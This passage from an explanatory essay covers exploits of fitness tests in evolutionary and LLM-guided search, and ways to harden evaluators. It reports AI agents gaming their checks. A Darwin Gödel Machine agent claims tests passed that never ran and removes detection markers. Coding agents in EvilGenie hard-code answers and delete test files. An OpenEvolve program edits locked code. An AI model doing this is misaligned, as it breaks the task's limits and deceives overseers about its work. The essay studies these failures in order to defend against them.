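| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The more robots the experimenter tests, the more the winning score overstates the winner's quality, but the winner also gets better, so selection still works. If robots can exploit the test, however, testing more of them can make the winner worse, because it raises the chance that the winner is not a real solution.

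Lucky scores and exploits also differ in heredity. A robot's offspring do not inherit its luck, so random error lowers the heritability in the breeder's equation and slows progress. They do inherit a body that scores well by falling over. A high score that disappears in the next generation was probably luck, while one that persists may be either a real improvement or an exploit.

Both cases are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Zhang and colleagues quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong for the noisy robots, whose scores remain useful once the experimenter discounts them by half, but it fits the exploits well. Among robots that an engineer would build, the distance walked is probably a good guide to the quality of the gait, which is why she chose it. But selection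 soon produces robots that no engineer would build, and nobody has checked whether distance is a good guide for those. A strong correlation between score and quality in the first generation is therefore weak evidence that the two will still correlate in the hundredth.

Lehman and colleagues quote the first rule of biologists who evolve proteins in the laboratory: "you get what you select for".

### When an LLM writes the variations

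In LLM-guided evolution, the LLM generates candidates from a description of the task, so they can partly reflect what the experimenter wants, unlike random mutations. Exploits can still spread, because selection depends only on the candidates' scores. If the LLM writes 999 programs that do the task as intended and one exploit that outscores them, selection favors the exploit.

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" when they used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. One source was evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it should have held everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at each of those points but −1 halfway between them. If negative values improve the score, the search will tend to find functions that are negative only between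 the checked points. Another source was unreliable answers from cheap LLMs in the problem setup.

Other users of these systems have had similar trouble. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activity, reports unintentional exploitation of the evaluator as one of several problems. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had a program that created its own list type and changed what "length" meant.

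*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two exploits in more detail. When an LLM processes a long text, it stores information about earlier parts in a cache. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to evolve rules for deciding which entries to keep when space is limited. In two of four early runs, the winning program scored 95.6, the same as a cache with no limit. It lacked the step that cuts the list of entries to the permitted number, and the evaluator never checked the list's length.

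In a later run, a high-scoring program had altered code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks the sections that the LLM may change, but its default prompt didn't tell the LLM about the markers, and the software didn't enforce them. The researchers discarded this program and reported one from earlier in the run, which the search had already dropped.

### A false success in the Darwin Gödel Machine

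The instructions did forbid the change in the case of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. When its input became very long, the agents' LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes a log in which an agent reported that its code had passed tests it had never run. The agent later read its own log and so treated its changes as tested.

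Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the DGM could fix false reports of tool use. Each time an agent used a tool, its code recorded the result with special markers. If the LLM imitated such a record in ordinary text, it would copy the markers too, so the evaluator searched the text for them. An agent could earn up to one point per task for showing no sign of false tool reports, and then up to one more if the LLM used tools every time the agent called it. The final score was the average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

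Two agents stood out in 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried various solutions, such as deleting reported results when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. The second change removed the markers, despite an instruction not to alter them. With no markers to imitate, the LLM could keep inventing tool results without the evaluator detecting them.

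This resembles the deleted text files in the GenProg experiment, except that an LLM wrote the change. The evidence does not establish that the system set out to deceive its evaluator. The developers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is a common kind of tidying. The agent may have broken the instruction without aiming to defeat the check, but selection would have favoured the change either way.

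Exploits seem to be more common when agents can read the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the measure more often when the checking code was not hidden. This is to be expected, because an LLM that can read the evaluator can see which conditions it fails to check, and can make many coordinated changes in one step. A random mutation can find a loophole only by chance, and would practically never produce a new type of list with a false length.

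Hiding the answers and scores is not always practical. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well LLMs can improve the code around an agent. The LLM that writes the changes can read the expected answers and the scores because it needs them to work out why the agent failed. The researchers had to guard against an LLM that passed protected answers to the agent, looked up the benchmark's answers on the web, or got around the restrictions on web searches.

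The choice of LLM probably matters too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing LLMs, cites a tool-use benchmark on which the rate of exploiting the test was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of it with further training by trial and error. This was a single comparison within one family of models and did not involve evolution, but it suggests that two LLMs could introduce exploits into the same search at very different rates.

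### How common exploits are

The stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection show that exploits occur and how they work, but not how often they occur. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which also includes legitimate designs that surprised their makers. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Drawing on their long experience, Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field, but they did not measure this.

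*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), has the same limitation. They present 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, and conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI.

Collections like these could make exploits seem more common than they are, since people submit good stories and forget routine successes. But they could also leave out many exploits, because someone has to notice an exploit to report it. A falling tower is easy to spot on video, but a robot that gets a tenth of its speed from a small error in the simulator might pass as a success.

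Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, did measure rates. They examined 600 runs of LLM-guided evolution, made up of three search methods on five tasks with 40 runs each. Every run produced 200 programs, and GPT-5 mini wrote the variations. For each run, the researchers checked whether the best program had really done the task:

| Task | What the exploit did | Runs in which the best program was an exploit |
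|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | Scheduled 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
| Planning data transfers | Sent no data | 2 of 113 (1.8%) |
| Planning data transfers | Misreported its price | 2 of 113 (1.8%) |
| Scheduling requests to an LLM | Served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 (18%) |
| Packing circles in a square | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | None found | 0 of 120 |

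Even the low rates had large effects, because researchers usually report the best of several runs. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that outscores every valid program, the chance that the best of 40 runs is an exploit is 1 − 0.975^40, or 64%. On the transaction task, the top-scoring program was an exploit under two of the three methods. One exploit scored 21,277, while the best valid programs reached about 4,400, which made evolution look five times as good as drawing independent programs from the LLM. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, evolution's advantage was 2%.

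Selection also spread the exploits within runs. In the worst run on the transaction task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score that the exploit produced.

In the two tasks without exploits, the evaluator checked that the output was valid. This fits the idea that the evaluator matters more than the search method, but the samples are small. Finding no exploits in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, the rate on the transaction task. Only the task of scheduling requests to an LLM had a clearly higher rate, at 18%.

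The rates also changed with the LLM. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the variations, Oved and colleagues checked 118 winning programs on the transaction task and found no exploits, although three winners on the data-transfer task misreported their prices. Averaging the table into a general exploit rate for LLM-guided evolution would therefore be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* also argues that interfering with an evaluator and satisfying an incomplete test are different mechanisms and should not share one rate.

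These figures count only the kinds of exploit the researchers knew to check for. On the data-transfer task, the evaluator calculated prices from information the program supplied, so rerunning a suspicious program gave the same false price. The researchers detected the exploit only by comparing the network in the program's plan with the network the task had provided.

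## Ways to make a fitness test harder to exploit

Many of the fixes in the previous section each blocked only one exploit. Letting Sims's creatures settle before measuring, for example, did not fix the faults in his collision code. Other remedies work against a whole class of exploits, such as those that depend on simulator errors or on access to the evaluator. Each of these remedies has drawbacks and leaves some classes of exploits unaddressed.

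### Varying the conditions

A controller can rely on an error in a simulator only if the error is there in every trial. Jakobi (1997) used this fact to design a method in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. The experimenter decides which interactions between the robot and its surroundings the task requires, and models only those. The program changes the rest of the simulator at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller relying on it cannot score well consistently. It also varies the modelled interactions a little, so that controllers have to tolerate differences between the model and the real robot.

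Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Floreano and Mondada used. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator represented the junction by moving the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. A controller could have come to depend on that wall, so Jakobi made the sensors facing it return high values in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

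A run took about four hours and simulated 17 months of driving. An evolved controller then made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13. In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square under flickering lights, and it succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers evolved earlier on the real machine were about 80% reliable in favourable lighting and failed completely when the lights flickered.

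Adding noise is not enough. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey gave a simulated Khepera robot more noise than the real one has. The extra noise was present in every trial, so some controllers evolved to use it and then failed on the real robot.

How much variation is enough depends on how well the exploit pays. Suppose an honest controller scores g in every trial, while an exploit scores e in the share q of trials where the fault is present and nothing in the others. If fitness is the average over trials, the exploit still wins when

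q × e > g

If fitness is the average score over all trials, an exploit that scores three times as much as the intended behavior when a fault is present, and nothing otherwise, loses only if the fault is present in fewer than a third of the trials. Scoring each controller by its worst trial would remove the exploit as soon as one trial lacked the fault, but it would also give a low score to a controller that behaves as intended and has one unlucky trial.

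Nothing evolves if there is too much variation. On the triangle task, the type of controller used in the earlier experiments failed repeatedly, and Jakobi had to replace it with another. The experimenter also has to recognise the filler, which Jakobi says can be hard to spot. The method also doesn't prevent exploits that work under all conditions, such as a tall tower falling over, which works in a corridor of any width.

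### Repeating noisy tests

Repeating a fitness test reduces the effect of luck, which is not an exploit but can also cause a poor candidate to be selected. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe's accuracy depends partly on its seed, the random numbers that start its training. The researchers believe that a large early improvement in their run came from lucky seeds. They reduced the problem by training every candidate with several seeds.

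Repetition costs tests that could have gone to new candidates, but the trade is often worth it. Luck made up half of the winner's lead in the earlier example of noisy walking robots. If the experimenter averages five tests per robot, luck makes up only a sixth. With a budget of 1,000 tests, the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Winner's expected lead in score (metres) | Winner's expected lead in quality (metres) |
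|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots, one test each | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 200 robots, five tests each | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The second plan produces a slightly better winner, and the winner's score is much closer to its true performance. But a robot that exploits the test will do so in all five trials, so repetition makes its high score look more trustworthy.

### Checking against a real robot

Testing every candidate on a real robot would avoid simulator errors, but it is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which 100 generations on a Khepera robot took 65 hours. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a compromise called the transferability approach. The program tests a few candidates on the real robot and measures how well their behaviour matches the simulation. It uses these results to learn a function that predicts the match for untested candidates. Selection can then use this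 prediction as a second objective alongside the simulated score, for example with Pareto selection.

Suppose one gait covers 6 metres in simulation and 1 metre in reality, while another covers 4 metres in simulation and 3.8 in reality. The first gait wins if only simulated distance counts. After the two real tests, the program predicts a poor match between simulation and reality for untested gaits that resemble the first one, perhaps because they also vibrate against the ground, so those gaits lose their advantage. The six-legged robot that recovered from damage similarly corrected its simulated predictions after each real trial.

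The predictions are least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the robot has tried, and evolution keeps producing such behaviour, so the program needs new real tests as the population changes. This approach also corrects only the simulator. If the fitness function rewards the wrong thing, real tests will reward it too. A tower that scores well by falling over in simulation will also score well by falling over in reality.

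### Separating candidates from the evaluator

Some exploits require access to the evaluator. The GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers could not have done so if the evaluator had kept them out of its reach. Software that enforced its locks would have stopped the altered code in OpenEvolve.

Preventing a program from editing its evaluator does not fully separate the two. AlphaEvolve's programs cannot modify the evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that they sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of object. If a program returns a list with its own definition of "length", the evaluator runs the program's code to measure it. A safer evaluator accepts only plain numbers or text and calculates everything else itself. It would also have caught the programs that misreported their prices in the study by Oved and colleagues, provided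 it calculated prices from the original network.

A benchmark for coding agents gives some idea of how much this kind of protection would prevent. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave three agents 154 hard programming-contest problems: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents could read, edit and delete the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents made 435 submissions between them:

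| Behaviour | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Changed the test script before running it | 1 |
| Hard-coded answers to particular tests | 4 |
| Wrote a shortcut that is not a general solution | 31 |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 5 |

Blocking edits would have prevented the first and last kinds of behaviour, and hiding the tests would have made hard-coding much harder. Neither measure would have ruled out the shortcuts, 30 of which came from Claude Code. One of these programs solved small inputs properly and returned 0 for all large ones, because 0 was probably the right answer for most of them.

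### Held-out tests

A held-out test is hidden from the candidates, and its result does not affect selection. It helps detect candidates that fit the particular cases used for scoring, such as the agents that learned to eat after poison and refuse after food.

In the Gemini study, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs. Its score left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an LLM's safeguards, but the researchers later tested the probes on them:

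| Probe | Overall test error | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting type of design | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Winner from early in the run | 2.9% | 42.3% |
| Winner from the end of the run | 2.5% | 11.3% |

The evolved probes were better overall. For example, the final one missed 4.8% of attacks placed in very long inputs, compared with 87.9% for the starting design. But the gains on test data were smaller than expected from the optimized score, which also did not reveal that the early winner had become much worse at recognising jailbreaks.

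Held-out tests worked less well at detecting exploits in EvilGenie. Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across the 154 problems, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were exploits, three were shortcuts, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test because both sets came from the same poorly chosen collection.

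The hidden tests were still useful as a filter that was easy to run. On the problems with sound tests, the only exploit that passed every hidden test was the edited test script, whose author had written a correct program anyway.

Hidden cases from the same source as the visible ones mostly show whether a candidate has memorised particular cases. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, similarly distinguishes coping with conditions close to those of the test from coping with broadly different ones. To test for the second, the experimenter has to think of conditions missing from the fitness function, as the Gemini researchers did with jailbreaks.

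### Exact checks

In mathematics and programming, an evaluator can sometimes verify that a requirement holds in every case instead of testing a sample. This removes exploits that break the requirement between the sampled points, such as the function that was negative everywhere except at the points AlphaEvolve's evaluator checked.

Exact arithmetic removes exploits that depend on rounding. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so an evaluator that checks whether circles overlap has to allow tiny overlaps. If it allows overlaps of up to a millionth, selection will favour arrangements in which many pairs overlap by almost that much. An evaluator that uses exact fractions needs no such allowance. Two circles of radius 1, centred at (0, 0) and (6/5, 8/5), touch without overlapping, because 36/25 + 64/25 is exactly 4, the square of the required distance. Exact arithmetic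 is slower, because the fractions can grow very long during a calculation, so an experimenter can search with ordinary numbers and check only the best results exactly.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but someone still has to write the statement to be proved.

GenProg's faulty sorting program shows the limit of this approach. One could prove that its output, an empty list, is always in order. The experimenters needed a second condition, that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. A proof checker can't detect that this condition is missing, and proving the incomplete statement might make people less likely to look for it.

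Tests can also be stricter than the task. One EvilGenie problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, a huge number of pairs qualify, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 submissions on those problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the others. An agent that hard-codes answers may also have solved the problem as stated. In an evolving population, only exploits would get the top score on a test that no honest candidate can pass.

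### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads a candidate's code and decides whether it solves the task or exploits the test, so it can catch exploits that nobody has described in advance. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared several LLM judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit. On the nine problems with unsound tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two exploits. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to what the judge detected.

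The sample contained only 12 confirmed exploits, and people reviewed only the 27 submissions that looked suspicious, so an exploit that escaped every method would not appear in these figures. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with LLM judges on larger codebases.

EvilGenie tests coding agents, not evolving populations. Each agent had ten minutes per problem, and the judge's verdict had no effect on what the agents wrote next. An evolutionary search may produce thousands of programs and breed from the ones the judge approves. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a judge would be if selection acted on its verdicts.

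### Patching and rerunning

AlphaEvolve's developers also tried to find loopholes before a run began. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is based on interviews and usage records from 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians' interface included a critique agent, an LLM that compared each proposed experiment with a list of loopholes the developers had already encountered. They could also test the evaluator on their own computers before starting an expensive run.

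*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the critique agent as effective at finding common loopholes, but exploits still appeared often during the runs. One user said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The researchers acknowledge having limited evidence for how well their tools work, and they do not report how many loopholes the critique agent caught or missed.

The mathematicians dealt with the remaining exploits by trial and error. They ran short experiments, looked at pictures of the best constructions, changed the evaluator when something was wrong, and started again. They let experiments run for several days only after a series of such corrections. This method takes a lot of expert attention, and they did not have to worry much about the cost of computing.

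The Gemini researchers recommend a similar cycle, with each run larger than the last. They also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, and some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success. This exploit stopped working after the researchers counted missing responses as failures. They found that surprising failures like this were common.

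A fitness test can still have loopholes after a run that reveals none. Suppose one random design in 1,000 would exploit a test's first loophole, one in 10,000 its second and one in 100,000 its third. A run of 10,000 random designs is almost certain to reveal the first and has a 63% chance of revealing the second. Once the experimenter has patched both, another run of the same size has a 90% chance of revealing nothing. If she then trusts the test and tries a million designs, at least one will almost certainly exploit the third loophole.

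Every patch to a fitness test also changes what selection favours. Krcah's fix for motionless towers, for example, rewarded towers that toppled. Patching is still worthwhile, because the remaining loopholes may be harder to reach than the intended solution. But the experimenter learns about those loopholes only by running the search again and examining the winners.

### In the score or outside it

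A detector can either affect the score or serve as a separate audit. Suppose an LLM judge catches 99% of exploits, and the program gives everything it flags a score of zero. Most exploits leave no offspring, so more of the search can go to legitimate designs. But if the search produces 500 exploits and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets through. Its descendants inherit whatever caused the judge to miss it. After a few generations, most exploits in the population may be ones the judge misses, and its 99% success rate no longer applies. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the fast replicators in Ofria's experiment both got past detectors that affected their chances of reproducing.

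If the experimenter keeps the exploit detector out of the fitness score and applies it only to the final winners, no candidate gains offspring by evading it, so its results are much more informative. However, exploits can take over the population during the run, and the experimenter may discover only at the end that the run was wasted.

An audit loses value if a researcher keeps rerunning the search until a winner passes. If every run ends in an exploit and the audit misses 5% of exploits, the chance that at least one of 20 winners passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Rerunning the search still selects for undetected exploits much less strongly than including a detector in the fitness score, because the audit is applied to 20 winners instead of thousands of candidates.

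It therefore seems best to include exact checks in the score and keep at least one fallible judge or held-out measure outside it. A candidate can pass a correct exact check only by meeting the requirement. An experimenter who expects many reruns can also reserve another test for the final design.

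## Evolved designs compared with engineered ones

An evolved design can pass a sound test without exploiting a loophole and still look nothing like what an engineer would have built. An engineer works from a specification and combines parts whose function she understands, so she can usually explain why the result works and predict when it will fail. Selection keeps whatever passes the test, whether or not anyone understands it. This difference affects what a design depends on, how well it performs, how it responds to new conditions, and whether people can work out how it functions.

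### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

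Telling the two tones apart would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock or outside components. The evolved circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, whose cells respond within 5 billionths of a second. One cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Each genotype was a string of 1,800 binary digits that set the cells directly. The equipment played every circuit five half-second bursts of each tone and measured its output voltage. Apart from some scaling, the score was

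|average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

An earlier test that only checked whether the voltage was above or below a threshold had failed, because small improvements did not raise the score. Thompson also had to calibrate the two averages. Without calibration, circuits that passed the input through to the output got a small positive score, and the population never evolved past them.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 it made no visible errors. Testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

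Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit used only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range the population had experienced, about 26 to 36 °C at the chip's surface. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which makes it sound more fragile than it was.

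The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when it was moved to another part of the same chip. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Hand-made circuits can vary between chips too. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern FPGAs of the same model. It ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. Engineers of digital circuits avoid this problem with a clock, which gives every cell time to settle at 0 or 1 before the next step, so small differences in speed do no harm. Thompson had removed the clock, and nothing in his test favoured circuits that would work on other chips. He proposed the same remedy that Jakobi used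 when he randomized his simulator, which in this case meant testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

Evolved software can also depend on incidental conditions. Lehman and colleagues recount how Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for forwarding a chosen input signal. The set seemed too small to work, but it passed every possible case because it relied on the order in which the software happened to evaluate rules. Changing that order could break the solution even if the rules stayed the same.

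### An antenna that beat the contractor's

Evolution can also produce designs that outperform conventional ones. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes two algorithms that evolved antennas for the mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. The genotype was a tree of construction steps in one algorithm and a list of numbers in the other.

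NASA's contractor had designed an antenna by hand, a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound around a common axis) according to Lohn, Hornby and colleagues. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and Hornby and colleagues report that both outperformed the contractor's. Each satellite carried two antennas. On a mock-up of the satellite, efficiency was 38% with a pair of the contractor's antennas and 93% with a pair of evolved ones.

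The mission's requirements changed while the first evolved antennas were going through flight tests. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, the algorithms needed only minimal changes. SpaceNews reported that the first design had taken about 10 hours of computing and that the redesign took less than a month, which is very quick for space hardware. The knowledge the team had put into the simulator and fitness function was still useful after the specification changed, whereas much of the work in a hand-made design might not have been.

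The comparison was with a single hand-made antenna, so it doesn't show that evolution beats the best antenna engineers can do. Thompson similarly thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Engineers also contributed a lot to the evolved antenna by choosing its basic form, a single bent wire. Evolution then searched for the best way to bend it.

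### Robots that spin towards the light

Thompson's circuit was fragile, but some evolved designs are more robust than the engineered alternative. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. In Valentino Braitenberg's well-known hand design for such a robot, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left, towards the light. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the connection strengths, partly to see whether it would arrive at the same solution.

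The evolved robots reached the light, but some drove backwards and others spun in off-centre loops that gradually carried them there. Spinning looks inefficient, but it had three advantages:

- It still worked at high motor speeds, at which Braitenberg's design could not correct its course quickly enough.
- It tolerated differences between individual robots better.
- It was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

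Spinning was also much easier to find. A large share of all possible settings makes a robot spin, and the behavior can be tuned just by changing how tight the loops are. Few settings produce Braitenberg's solution, because it needs a delicate balance between slight left and slight right turns. A spinning robot's offspring therefore usually still spin, whereas a small mutation can easily ruin the balanced design, as it could with the finely balanced walker in the first section.

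Selection for offspring that still work may also explain why Thompson's circuit was so small, as Thompson himself suggested. His program made an average of 2.7 changes to each new genotype, spread over 100 cells. If all the cells had mattered, only about 7% of offspring would have had every important cell unchanged. With 32 cells in use, about 42% would. The circuit was therefore robust to mutation, which occurred in every generation, but not to being moved to another part of the chip, which had never happened during its evolution.

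### Taking evolved designs apart

According to Thompson, engineers keep a large design understandable by breaking it into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and then treating each part as a single unit in a larger design. They can then find a fault by testing the parts one at a time. His evolved circuit had feedback loops throughout and no obvious parts, since neither the fitness function nor the encoding favoured modules.

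Engineers who later probed the circuit explained part of how it worked. They treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and got a diagram with three sections. When the input goes high, the loops in the first two sections settle within 20 billionths of a second and stay still. When the input goes low, the circuit takes 200 billionths of a second to set the correct output, which depends on how long the input was high. The circuit therefore somehow retains the length of the pulse, although the engineers detected no activity during it.

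They could explain how the second and third sections turn a difference in the first section's behaviour into a steady output. They also worked out that the unconnected cells mattered because all of them lay on or next to wires where signal timing was critical. But they could not find out how the first section retains the length of the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. They guessed that a charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip.

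Even this partial analysis showed that errors are very unlikely to build up over months of use, because every high pulse resets the circuit to the same stable state. A fitness test lasting a few seconds could not have established this.

Other evolved designs are easy to understand. Peter Bentley evolved tables by scoring them on whether they had a flat top, stood upright under a load, and were light enough to carry. Lehman and colleagues report that one of the tables was built and stayed in use for almost two decades. In another experiment they describe, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. One lineage evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the last nutrient. It is easy to see how the counter works and why it would presumably fail on a trail of another length. How easy a design is to understand therefore seems to depend mostly on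 its material. An FPGA without a clock has far more hidden interactions than a table made of blocks or a program in an ordinary language.

Selection can favour modular designs if it penalises connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved neural networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an image. Selecting for performance alone mostly produced non-modular networks. Also selecting for fewer connections made the networks much more modular, and they adapted faster to new tasks.

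Linking every one of eight inputs to every one of eight processing units takes 64 connections, but splitting the inputs and units into two separate groups of four takes only 32. If the halves of the image are unrelated, the other 32 connections contribute nothing and still use resources. An experimenter who wants a design that people can repair therefore has to select for ease of repair or choose building blocks that encourage it. Even a modular network can be hard to understand, because someone has to work out what each module does.

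### What a gradient adds

Developers train most neural networks today by gradient descent, rather than designing them by hand or evolving them. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the error, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Selection, by contrast, uses only one score per candidate, which does not show which part of the candidate was responsible for that score.

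Suppose that a robot's distance depends on two settings. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 centimetres, and raising the second adds 1 centimetre, but the experimenter does not know this. She tests four variants:

| Change to first setting | Change to second setting | Change in distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +4 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 |

Truncation selection would keep the first variant and discard the information in the others. Modern evolution strategies use all four results, multiplying each change by the result it brought and averaging the products. This gives (4 + 2 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 3 for the first setting and (4 − 2 − 2 + 4) / 4 = 1 for the second, which are the two slopes. If the robot's controller and its surroundings were available as smooth formulas, gradient descent would get the same slopes from one test and one backward calculation.

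The difference grows with the number of settings. With N random variants of a network that has d weights, the agreement between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

√(N / (N + d))

where 1 means that they match and 0 means that they are unrelated. For 30 variants of a network with a billion weights, this is about 0.0002, which sounds hopeless.

Yet Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned LLMs with billions of weights using only 30 variants per step. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, their method did better than two standard forms of reinforcement learning. One plausible explanation is that a pretrained LLM can already almost do the task, so many directions lead to an improvement and the method does not need to find the best one. *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) replied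 that evolution strategies could roughly match a standard method on new tasks but made the models lose much more of their earlier abilities. Both papers used models that gradient descent had already trained on huge amounts of text, so their results are little evidence that selection could produce an LLM from scratch.

Selection needs only a score, so it can be used for choices such as whether to add a leg to a robot or change a switch on a chip, where gradient descent has no slope to calculate. An evolution strategy scores altered copies of a network, so it also favours settings that still work well after small changes. Gradient descent calculates the slope at a single point, so it can settle on a design that a small change would ruin.

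### Evolution or more attempts

A simpler alternative to LLM-guided evolution is to ask the LLM for many independent programs and keep the best one. Researchers usually compare the two methods by generating the same number of programs with each. Oved and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because an evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive. Each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes), while each independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of programs, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens.

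They replayed their 600 evolutionary runs against up to 8,000 independent programs per task, counting tokens and removing exploits. The ranges below cover the three evolutionary methods they tested:

| Task | Evolution's lead with equal programs | Evolution's lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading out points) | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
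| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling requests to an LLM | 0% | 0% |

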